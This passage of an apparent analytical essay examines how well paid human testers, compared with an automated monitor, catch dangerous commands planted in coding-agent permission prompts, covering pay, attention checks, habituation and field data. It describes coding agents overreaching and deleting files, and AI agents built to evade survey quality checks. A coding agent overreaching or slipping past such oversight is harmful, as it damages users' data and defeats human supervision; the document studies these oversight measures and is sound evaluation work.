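If 10% of commands are dangerous, the first part of the formula is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. When misses and false alarms are equally bad and correct decisions are equally valuable, the second part is 1, so β is 9. The reviewer should then block any command that is more likely than not to be dangerous. A miss might be 100 times as bad as a false alarm if the command would delete a customer database. If correct decisions also carry no reward, β falls to 0.09, and the reviewer should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

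A paid participant on a flat fee faces neither situation. The fee is the same whatever they click, so in money all four values are zero and the formula gives no answer. Time breaks the tie. If the agent has to try again after a refusal, blocking a harmless command makes the session longer, so a false alarm has a small cost. A catch still earns nothing and a miss still costs nothing. The top of the fraction is now positive and the bottom is zero, so β is infinite and no amount of evidence justifies blocking. (If blocking a dangerous command also takes extra time, the case for approving is stronger still.)

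Since the participant is going to approve anyway, they have no financial reason to read the command. In a $10 session with 100 prompts, someone who spends ten seconds per prompt finishes in about 17 minutes and earns $36 an hour, while someone who clicks "approve" after two seconds finishes in just over three minutes and earns $180 an hour. As long as the researchers pay everyone who finishes, approving everything earns the most per hour.

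People don't always act to maximize their pay, though. Yan's participants received a flat $10, yet those who decided on every action spent around eight seconds on each decision and blocked about 60% of the overreach. Clicking through instantly would have saved them only about two minutes of an 11-minute session, so the temptation was weak. It would be stronger in a session with 50 or 100 prompts. Anthropic hasn't said whether its testers could finish sooner by approving faster.

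### What paying more would change

Raising a flat fee doesn't change β, because the fee doesn't appear in the formula. Experiments on MTurk suggest that it may not improve people's work either. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, paid workers at different rates to sort sets of traffic-camera images by time. Better-paid workers did more sets but were no more accurate. Workers at every rate tended to think they deserved somewhat more than they got, so higher pay may have raised their idea of a fair wage rather than their effort.

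High pay can make the sample worse. Naiakshina and colleagues point out that studies of developers often pay much more than studies of ordinary users, which gives people who can't program a reason to pose as developers.

Paying for good results is more promising. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues offered MTurk workers a bonus for good enough work. The bonus improved their work on a task similar to looking for planted commands, in which they looked for spelling mistakes that the researchers had put into a text. The exact standard they had to reach made little difference, but the bonus had to be large enough to notice. Bonuses didn't help on tasks where trying harder made little difference to the result, so a bonus might help only testers who can read shell commands.

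Ho and colleagues found that workers treat an ordinary fee as partly a payment for quality, because they believe a researcher may reject poor work. This weakens the argument that a flat fee rewards approving everything. But the same belief could make the problem worse if testers think the vendor will judge them on whether the coding task gets done, because they may then worry more about holding up the agent than about approving a bad command.

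Researchers who pay for results have to choose the rewards carefully. A bonus of $1 for every catch, with no penalty for false alarms, would make β zero if blocking took no time, and participants would earn the most by blocking everything. The Scale X game avoids this by taking points away for both kinds of mistake. But the penalties in any such scheme determine how suspicious participants should be. A trial with a large penalty for misses will produce a higher catch rate than one with a small penalty, even if the participants are equally good at spotting danger. Researchers would have to choose penalties that resemble the stakes in real work, which differ greatly between a hobby project and a bank.

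### What participants are told

Instructions can change the result even more than pay. After the first password experiment, the researchers added another 20 students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) reports that 14 of the 20 students told to store passwords securely at least attempted to do so, compared with only 2 of the 20 who weren't told. The sample is small, but a 60-percentage-point difference is far too large to attribute to chance. Many of the students evidently had some idea how to store passwords securely but didn't try unless told to.

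In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 44 freelancers to review a piece of working code that stored passwords insecurely. Reviewing code is closer to the task in a monitor comparison than writing it is. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, mentioning security had a similar effect to the one in the programming studies.

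Testers who sign up for a "coding study" are in much the same position as the students who thought they were testing a programming tool. They may treat the prompts as part of the software and click through them to reach the real task. If so, a low catch rate doesn't show how well they could review commands if that were their job. Participants who know the study is about danger, by contrast, look for it and probably block more commands overall, including harmless ones.

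Anthropic defends its approach as standard blind-study design, which is fair up to a point. Nobody warns programmers at work that the next prompt contains a dangerous command, so a trial that gave this warning would measure a level of alertness that few people sustain during ordinary work. Researchers in many fields hide a study's purpose for this reason.

Blinding in medicine is only a partial comparison, because Anthropic's testers knew less than patients in a blind drug trial. Those patients don't know whether they are getting the drug or the placebo, but they know which illness the doctors are trying to treat. The testers didn't know what they were supposed to guard against, and may not have known that they were guarding against anything. A programmer who uses a coding agent at work at least knows that the prompts are there to stop the agent from doing damage, and has their own files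 to lose.

Researchers also hide the purpose to prevent demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and help them find it. These effects seem fairly small in online studies. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, tried to cause them in 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. They told some participants that they expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. The two groups' answers differed by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers said outright that participants would be doing them a favour, the difference grew to about 0.6.

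For a yes-or-no decision with a catch rate of 13.6%, one standard deviation is about 34 percentage points. An effect of 0.13 standard deviations would be 4 or 5 percentage points, and an effect of 0.6 would be about 20. This is only a rough guide because none of the 11 tasks involved reviewing an agent's actions.

Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less evidence of these effects. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to confirm the expectation had no consistent effect.

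Researchers probably don't need to worry much about participants guessing the hypothesis. The larger risk is that participants don't know what their job is. Researchers can probably explain the job without giving away the test. Yan's consent screen said only that the study was about working with an AI assistant, but the instruction to supervise that assistant made the participants' responsibility clear.

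The AI monitor is always told its task. Anthropic's trial compared a model that had a detailed brief on dangerous commands with people who had none. This is a realistic comparison of two products as people use them now, but a poor test of whether people or models are better at recognising danger. Researchers could answer both questions by randomly dividing participants into two groups, telling one only that they will use a coding agent and giving the other the same rules as the monitor.

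## How much attention paid participants give

A participant who can read shell commands and knows the job is to check them may still click "approve" without looking. Survey researchers have struggled with inattentive participants for years and have standard ways of catching them.

### What attention checks catch

One well-known attention check looks like an ordinary survey question, for example about which sports people play. A sentence in its instructions tells participants to ignore the answers and click on the title instead. Anyone who picks a sport hasn't read the instructions. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, first tried it on paper. Among students with no particular interest in psychology, 28.7% failed. In a similar group taking it under supervision, 14% failed.

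In a later experiment with 213 people, 46% failed the attention check. All participants also said how much they would pay for a can of soda from either a run-down grocery store or a fancy resort. Those who passed the check offered about a dollar more at the resort, as earlier research had found, but those who failed showed no reliable difference. When the researchers analysed everyone together, the effect disappeared.

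Oppenheimer and colleagues then made a new group repeat the check until they passed. Of the 144 participants, 50 failed the first time, but after reading the instructions, those 50 answered the soda question much like everyone else. So prompting people to read again can reduce inattention, which isn't just a fixed trait of certain people.

Those participants came from universities. In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) gave two attention checks to people from several online sources. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) used five checks and several other signs of quality, such as finishing slowly enough to have read the questions. They also showed each participant a 75-second video and later asked which of three descriptions matched it.

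| Source of participants | Passed both checks (Peer and colleagues) | Met all quality criteria (Douglas and colleagues) | Identified their video (Douglas and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prolific | 68.7% | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| MTurk, through the recruitment service CloudResearch | 46.6% | 62.0% | 81.8% |
| MTurk directly | 45.5% | 26.4% | 52.2% |
| Qualtrics | 22.5% | 53.2% | 75.0% |
| University students | Not tested | 52.8% | 73.0% |

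Peer and colleagues collected these figures with all quality filters off. With filters on, CloudResearch did slightly better than Prolific on the attention checks. Three of the paper's five authors worked for Prolific, but Douglas and colleagues, who had no ties to any platform, also ranked Prolific first.

MTurk's 26.4% doesn't measure attention alone, because many participants failed the criteria for sharing a location with someone else or for saying their own data weren't good enough to use. The video question is a better measure of attention. On MTurk, 94% of participants selected "strongly agree" when told to, and 98% could multiply 3 by 4, but only 52.2% identified the video. Since guessing alone would give 33%, about 28% of the MTurk participants remembered their video after a correction for guessing, compared with about 75% on Prolific.

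Approval ratings don't reliably screen out inattentive participants. In Peer and colleagues' first study, the median self-reported approval rating was 98% among participants from each of MTurk, CloudResearch and Prolific, although their attention differed widely. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* gives a likely explanation. Academic researchers are expected to pay everyone who finishes, so they rarely reject careless workers.

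### One check and fifty prompts

Passing an attention check shows only that someone read one set of instructions once. They may still not read the fiftieth permission prompt, which looks much like the 49 before it. Experienced participants may also recognise attention checks, as Peer and colleagues suggest, and read those questions more carefully than the rest.

Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend making an attention check resemble the task around it. In a trial of an agent, the check could be a permission prompt with the words "deny this request to show that you are reading". But participants would then know that researchers tamper with the prompts, which had to stay hidden in Anthropic's trial. A check before the session avoids this problem, but it measures attention before the repetition begins.

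Researchers must decide whether to exclude people who fail attention checks. Excluding them usually raises the human catch rate, but the result then describes only attentive participants. That is reasonable if the researchers want to know how well people can recognise danger. If they want to know what a typical user would stop, they should keep inattentive participants, because some users are inattentive too. But a crowdworker paid a flat fee may be much less attentive than a programmer whose own files are at risk.

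The timing of the attention check also matters. Noticing a dangerous command might make a participant read more carefully for the rest of the session. If the check comes after the command, people who noticed the danger would be more likely to pass, and excluding those who fail would inflate the catch rate. It is safer to put the check first and report the results with and without the people who failed. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention attention checks.

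### Participants who let AI answer

Attention checks are designed to catch careless people, not AI. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that language models follow written instructions well and can pass these checks. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys on its own, gave coherent answers and evaded the usual quality checks. The study showed that AI could replace participants, but it did not measure how often this happens.

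Estimates of how often paid participants use AI to answer differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin reported on a survey about drones that they ran in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk for copying the questions and pasting in answers, or for admitting to using AI, but could not confirm individual cases.

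In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people they met in person. They kept the five tests that people nearly always passed and agents often failed. Among the people they met, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the figure ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text, so the failure rates don't show how many participants were AI agents.

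A study funded by Prolific found much less. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool. Still, all three recent studies found far more suspicious responses on MTurk than on Prolific. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so this difference now matters mostly for reading older studies.

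In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier for an AI agent than keeping an account on a well-run platform. Prolific and CloudResearch track each member's identity, device and behaviour over time, and look for groups of accounts that act alike. One co-author works for Prolific and another has advised it, but Zhang and colleagues also found that sign-up procedures on the platforms with low failure rates make it hard to run many agents at once. The best agent Zhang and colleagues built, with full knowledge of the tests, escaped detection but cost $6.23 per survey to earn a $1 fee.

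If some participants ask a chatbot about each command and pass on its verdict, the study is partly comparing the AI monitor with another AI. If the chatbot is good at spotting danger, the human catch rate will be too high. Suppose that 10% of the testers in Anthropic's trial had relied on a model that caught 89% of dangerous commands. They would have contributed 8.9 percentage points of the overall 13.6% catch rate, and the other testers would have caught only about 5%. At most about 15% of testers could have used AI help of that quality, because otherwise the overall rate would have been higher than 13.6%.

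In Anthropic's published counts, testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Testers asking a chatbot for help would produce a pattern like this, but so would some commands looking alarming to anyone. The second explanation seems more likely, since clicking "approve" is quicker than asking a chatbot.

AI can also lower the human catch rate. A participant's AI agent might approve everything if told to finish the session quickly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct, compared with 90.9%), even though all the chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. These participants may have used AI to write their longer answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Participants could treat permission prompts the same way, since those require only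 a click.

AI use is also harder to detect when participants only approve or deny, because they don't type anything and Zhang and colleagues' most effective test was based on how people type. Researchers could instead record when participants copy a command or switch to another window. Researchers could also hide instructions on the page that only an AI agent would read.

Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, 29.4% of responses were low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they flagged none of the 50 people they asked not to use AI and 4 of the 50 they didn't ask. That difference could be due to chance, but the request is easy to add.

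### Why attention falls during a session

A participant who reads the first prompt carefully may approve the fiftieth without reading it. This has at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies.

Fatigue is tiredness from sustained effort. It should make people worse at the rest of their work too, and rest should relieve it.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to notice rare signals the longer they keep watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 by having people watch a moving pointer for occasional double-length jumps. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites his work alongside the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false alarms.

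Habituation is the weakening of a response to a prompt after many harmless repetitions. It can happen to someone who isn't tired, and it depends more on how often they have seen that kind of prompt than on how long they have been working. A prompt that looks different should restore some of the response.

In real work these causes are hard to separate. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues add that people using an agent have to supervise it while getting their own work done. Attention can therefore be poor from the start, before fatigue or repetition sets in.

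The best field evidence on repetition comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people over several months as they repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote about 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code as they gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

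Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The median time reviewers took to respond also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because they had more work waiting.

A trial could better separate the causes by giving some participants a break halfway through and changing the look of the prompt for others. If only the new look restored the catch rate, habituation would be the likely cause. If only the break helped, fatigue or the vigilance decrement would be more plausible.

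### The fall from 17% to 5%

Any of these causes could explain why testers in Anthropic's trial blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those tested late may have been less careful from the start.

Whether a higher miss rate among testers who had already seen many prompts shows declining attention depends on how the software chose which prompt to replace. Suppose it always replaced one 20 minutes into the session. A tester who spent 40 seconds on each prompt and the work around it would have seen 30 prompts by then, while someone who spent 20 seconds would have seen 60. The testers who had seen more prompts would be those who click quickly, and they would probably miss more even if nobody's attention had changed during the session.

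Choosing the position at random beforehand would mostly prevent this, although careful testers might still drop out before reaching a late prompt. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session". The later commands were probably no harder to recognise, since auto mode's catch rate stayed flat.

Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group, but the overall catch rate of 13.6% puts a rough limit on the group's size. If testers in between did no better than those tested early, the late group can't have been more than about 28% of the total, or roughly 300 people. A larger late group would have made the overall rate lower.

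The decline also explains very little of the gap between people and the monitor. If every tester had blocked at the early rate, the overall human rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, still 72 points below auto mode. If the decline is a change within each person, it would matter more for someone who answers hundreds of prompts a day.

The Scale X game offers a partial comparison because each run contains several threats. scalex.dev grouped runs by the number of commands the player completed, so each curve follows the same runs from start to finish. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands, then missed more towards the end.

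Misses rise near the end of runs of every length, not after a particular number of commands. Since a run also lasts only about ten commands on average, the pattern doesn't look much like fatigue or habituation. The game's maker suggests that players may rush as the clock runs out. The rules may also create part of the pattern. The game freezes after a mistake, so a player who makes one just before time runs out may not get another turn. That makes a mistake more likely than a correct answer to be the last decision in a run.

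### How many testers were paying attention

A simple model shows that Anthropic's 13.6% is as ambiguous about attention as it is about programming skill. Let a be the share of testers who were paying attention when the dangerous command appeared, h the catch rate among those testers, and g the share of inattentive testers who blocked it anyway, perhaps by clicking at random. Then

catch rate = a × h + (1 − a) × g

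The trial measured the left side of the equation and none of the three quantities on the right. Many combinations give the same answer:

| Attentive testers (a) | Catch rate when attentive (h) | Blocking rate when inattentive (g) | Overall catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 13.6% | Does not apply | 13.6% |
| 23% | 60% | 0% | 13.6% |
| 19% | 60% | 3% | 13.6% |
| 15% | 89% | 0% | 13.6% |
| 0% | Does not apply | 13.6% | 13.6% |

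In the first row, everyone read the command, but most failed to recognise the danger or didn't think it was their job to stop it. Training or a clearer prompt might help them. In the second row, people who read the command usually caught the danger, but three-quarters of testers didn't read it. Showing them fewer prompts might help. In the fourth row, attentive testers did as well as auto mode.

The model fits the decline equally well. If attentive testers caught 60% throughout and the others caught nothing, the attentive share would have to fall from about 28% early in the session to 8% late. That could happen because people lost attention or because the late group was made up of fast clickers.

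A person may read some prompts and skip others. If each tester sees only one dangerous command, researchers can't distinguish a group in which 23% of people always read from one in which everyone reads 23% of the time. Showing each tester two commands would help tell them apart. If the same 23% always read and caught 60% of what they saw, about 8% of testers would catch both commands, compared with fewer than 2% if everyone had an independent 13.6% chance of catching each one. But noticing the first command may make a tester more alert to the second.

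Researchers could also check more directly whether people read the command, most simply by measuring the time between the prompt appearing and the click. Someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it, but a long delay doesn't prove that someone was reading. In Douglas and colleagues' survey, 82.6% of MTurk participants took longer than the minimum time needed to read the questions, yet barely half identified the video they had been shown. And in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users were no faster than the other participants.

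Researchers could also ask testers, right after the dangerous prompt, what they had just approved or denied. A tester who approved the command and can describe it was paying attention but misjudged the danger or didn't feel responsible for stopping it. A tester who can't describe it probably didn't read it, though some will forget what they read. Others will guess correctly without having read it. The question works only once per session, because testers will expect it after that.

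Eye tracking can show whether a tester's gaze reached the dangerous part of a command. It would be especially useful for a case like "npm run analyze" in the Scale X game, since players may never have looked at the history that revealed the danger. People can look at something without taking it in, so researchers would still need the recall question. If researchers track testers' eyes in a laboratory, the supervision may make the testers more attentive than they would be at home, as it seems to have done with Oppenheimer and colleagues' students.

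## How a staged task differs from real work

Ecological validity is how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in real work. Even an attentive participant who can read shell commands may behave differently when the code belongs to someone else. Without ecological validity, a trial can accurately record thousands of decisions and still give the wrong catch rate for programmers doing their own work.

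### What the test environment removes

Testers in Anthropic's trial had no code or data of their own to protect. This probably lowered their catch rate, partly because they cared less and partly because approving a command can be sensible when it only deletes a folder on a disposable test machine, which harms nobody. In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A trial that counts every approval as a miss would record such sensible decisions as failures.

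At work, the person who approves a bad command often suffers for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss, such as personal documents with no backup. Fear of such a loss should make people more careful, so its absence in a staged task should lower the catch rate too.

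Knowledge of the project matters most when a command looks ordinary. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project folder, which may be safe or not depending on how the project uses them. The owner may know that one of those files holds the only copy of last night's results, but a tester can't know that and will miss the danger more often. Testers may also raise more false alarms, because they don't know which commands that look alarming are harmless. But a command that sends passwords to a stranger is dangerous in any project. Anthropic called its commands clearly dangerous, so not knowing the project probably hurt its testers less than it would in a trial where the overreach was subtle.

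Someone who is unsure about a command at work can also investigate by opening the script it runs or asking the agent to explain it. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they ask an agent to justify a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefer to do it themselves. The text of a prompt often doesn't give enough information to judge a command. Zhong and colleagues point out that "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Testers who can't open the script will miss more of these cases, though the difference is small if few people would have opened it at work.

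The effect of colleagues is harder to predict. A programmer can ask a colleague about a strange command, and may take more care because a colleague would have to clean up any damage. In the practitioner survey, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But some interviewees trusted agents more because their employer had put safeguards around the agents. Workplaces also impose deadlines. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three hours.

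Testers have no product to ship and know that someone is evaluating them, so they may be more careful than a busy developer. Most of the features missing from the staged task suggest that the measured human catch rate is too low, but reasoning alone can't show which influences are stronger. Researchers have tested the question more directly with browser security warnings, where people also have to decide whether to stop or continue what they were doing.

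### Borrowed passwords and real ones

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to look up information on its website. They assigned 28 to use their own accounts, 19 to play a doctor with a made-up account, and 20 to play the same doctor but also be given a paragraph about keeping the password safe. Everyone worked alone in a university classroom for $25.

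As participants logged in, the researchers showed them increasingly obvious signs of an attack. They first removed the "https" and the lock icon that indicate a secure connection. At the next login, they put a maintenance notice in place of the picture each customer had chosen as proof of the bank's identity. Finally, they showed a full-page warning against continuing. The connection was secure throughout.

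At the full-page warning, 14 of the 22 people using their own accounts (64%) withheld their passwords, compared with 13 of the 35 role-players (37%). These counts leave out people whose behaviour the researchers couldn't confirm. The role-players also tended to ignore more warning signs, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037).

The result is fragile. When Schechter and colleagues compared the own-account group with only the role-players who had received no security advice, the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.184). Oddly, the role-players who had received the advice were the least likely to withhold their passwords (5 of 17 did). This may be chance, or the longer instructions may have made the exercise feel more like acting. The researchers also excluded three people in the own-account group who said they had entered their passwords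 when the software recorded that they hadn't. Counting them as they described themselves would reduce that group's rate of withholding from 64% to 56%.

An effect of this size would probably still leave the testers in Anthropic's trial far below auto mode's 89%. If using their own code raised their catch rate in the same proportion, it would go from 13.6% to about 23%. If it raised their odds of blocking by the same factor, the rate would reach about 32%. These are rough calculations, not forecasts, because passwords and shell commands are too different.

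Having something to lose also made people more careful only when the danger was hard to overlook. All 63 participants whose behaviour the researchers could confirm logged in when the lock icon was missing, including 27 who were using their own accounts. When their chosen picture disappeared, 23 of 25 people still entered their own passwords. A dangerous command inside a familiar-looking permission prompt may be more like a missing lock icon than a full-page warning. If so, moving a trial into people's own projects might change the result less than the password figures suggest.

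### Laboratory warnings and everyday warnings

Browsers show a warning when they can't confirm a website's identity. The cause may be an attack, but it is often a badly configured site. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information in a laboratory and showed them these warnings. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative sample and described the difficulties in *On the challenges in usable security lab studies* (2011).

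More than 40% of the participants in the repeat study said the laboratory had influenced them to continue past the warning, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, LERSSE, describes a large difference between what people did and what they said they would do in everyday life. Embarrassment may explain some of that difference, since people who have just clicked through a warning may not want to admit they would do the same at home.

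Field data provide a check on what people say. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used reports sent automatically by the Chrome and Firefox browsers to count what people did at more than 25 million real warnings. The table shows how often people continued past warnings about a site's identity, with bank websites as the laboratory setting:

| Study | Setting | Browser or warning | Continued |
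|---|---|---|---:|
| Schechter and colleagues | Laboratory, playing a role | Internet Explorer 7 | 63% |
| Schechter and colleagues | Laboratory, own account | Internet Explorer 7 | 36% |
| Sunshine and colleagues | Laboratory | Internet Explorer 7 | 90% |
| Sunshine and colleagues | Laboratory | Firefox 3 | 55% |
| Sotirakopoulos and colleagues | Laboratory | Internet Explorer 7 | 72% |
| Sotirakopoulos and colleagues | Laboratory | Firefox 3.5 | 80% |
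| Akhawe and Felt | Everyday use | Firefox, 2013 | 33.0% |
| Akhawe and Felt | Everyday use | Chrome, 2013 | 70.2% |

About 67% of Firefox users heeded the warning in everyday use, compared with 20% to 45% in the two laboratory experiments. This is the clearest sign that staged tasks can make people look more careless than they are. The comparison is imperfect, because the wording of the warning had changed in the meantime and the field figure comes from people who had chosen to use a test version of Firefox. The real warnings also appeared on all sorts of sites, while the experiments used banks. People have more reason to be careful with banks, so the low laboratory figures are more surprising.

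Chrome's 70.2% falls within the laboratory range, so people aren't always more careful in real life. But some of the gap between the browsers comes from how they count warnings. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits a second site nine times. Firefox would record one continuation out of two warnings, or 50%, while Chrome would record nine out of ten, or 90%.

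The laboratory figures also vary. Between 36% and 90% of participants continued past versions of the same Internet Explorer warning, depending on the study and on whose account they used. A catch rate from one staged trial of permission prompts could depend just as much on how the trial was set up.

Putting expert programmers on their own machines would not necessarily raise the catch rate either. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users continued past 8.9%. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people more willing to take risks, although Linux users continued past a smaller share of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did.

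The belief that people nearly always ignore warnings has persisted despite these findings. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that users click through more than 90% of such warnings without reading them, and compared this with fatigue from permission prompts. The click-through rates measured in the field were 33.0% and 70.2%, and those rates include everyone who continued, whether or not they had read the warning.

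### What practitioners say they do

For a closer look at permission prompts themselves, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---:|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
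| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These answers suggest that people approve requests to read files with little scrutiny and slow down when an agent wants to delete something or does something that doesn't fit the task. If that is accurate, an average across all prompts would understate how careful they are with the risky ones. They should notice a planted command that is both destructive and unrelated to the task.

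The same answers suggest that testers should have done much better than 13.6%. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant it administrator rights. Programmers on their own machines may well be more careful than paid testers. It is also easy to say "never" in a questionnaire, where the request comes with a label such as "sensitive data" and refusing doesn't hold up any work. Stated caution can differ widely from actual decisions. Yan's rule-writers, for example, approved most of the overreach they had asked to be consulted about.

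Some of the survey answers suggest overconfidence. While 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said elsewhere that they read requests carefully. And 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their understanding aloud, described it as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented. Even with better sampling, people can't report prompts they approved without noticing.

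Researchers can avoid relying on people's memory by giving them a staged task and also recording what they do on their own computers. *Replication* describes a phishing study that compared people's scores on a detection task with logs from a long-running study of their computer security habits. The same design would show whether people who catch planted commands in a trial also block risky ones at work.

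### What a 97% approval rate can show

Companies that make coding agents already have records of real decisions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of reflexive clicking. Some users surely click by reflex, but the approval rate can't show how many.

When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often people refuse harmless ones. If one of 1,000 prompts is dangerous, a programmer who blocks that command and 29 harmless ones has the same 97% approval rate as a programmer who approves it and blocks 30 harmless ones.

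Users reject 39% of plans, but comparing that rate with the rate for commands is only slightly more informative. A plan sets out a whole approach, and a user may reject it just to ask for a change. By the time a command appears, the user may already have approved the plan it belongs to. Even someone who read every word of both would reject far more plans than commands.

People who continue past a warning have not always ignored it. Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 people why they had just heeded or continued past a real browser warning. The reasons varied with the situation, and no single failing such as habituation explained most of the bad decisions. Akhawe and Felt also found that a fifth of the Firefox users who continued past a warning about a site's identity first switched off the option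 to remember their choice, which people clicking blindly would not have done.

The 97% also excludes actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The programmers most annoyed by prompts, who might approve nearly everything, may therefore contribute few decisions to the count.

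A staged trial can make people look better at stopping dangerous commands than they are in real work. In the trial, every tester saw the dangerous command and had a chance to stop it. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports and found 105 in which weaknesses in user review played a part. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, uninformative prompts contributed. If a programmer blocks 60% of the dangerous commands they see, but half of all dangerous commands run without a prompt, they stop only 30% of the total.

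### Comparing harm in real sessions

Counting actual harm avoids having to guess what an approval meant. Anthropic did this for Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a business's live database.

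At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, about 2.6 times the 2.4% rate in auto mode sessions. A gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The comparison has three main weaknesses.

First, these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63, the rate would be 2.4%. The modes would be equally safe, but auto mode would look much safer because the systems had flagged more of its harmless sessions. If they had flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would look less safe. Anthropic hasn't published the number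 of sessions in either mode or the share that it flagged.

Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode didn't become the default until August. People working on live systems may have preferred to approve each action themselves because a mistake there would do more harm. Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes production changes by hand would tend to encourage this choice. These users' sessions would then contain more production-level harm even if they reviewed commands well. Medical researchers meet the same problem when doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, who then do worse than patients who didn't take it. Auto mode users, however, could leave the agent running for longer, which gave it more chances to do damage in each session and would make auto mode look worse than it is.

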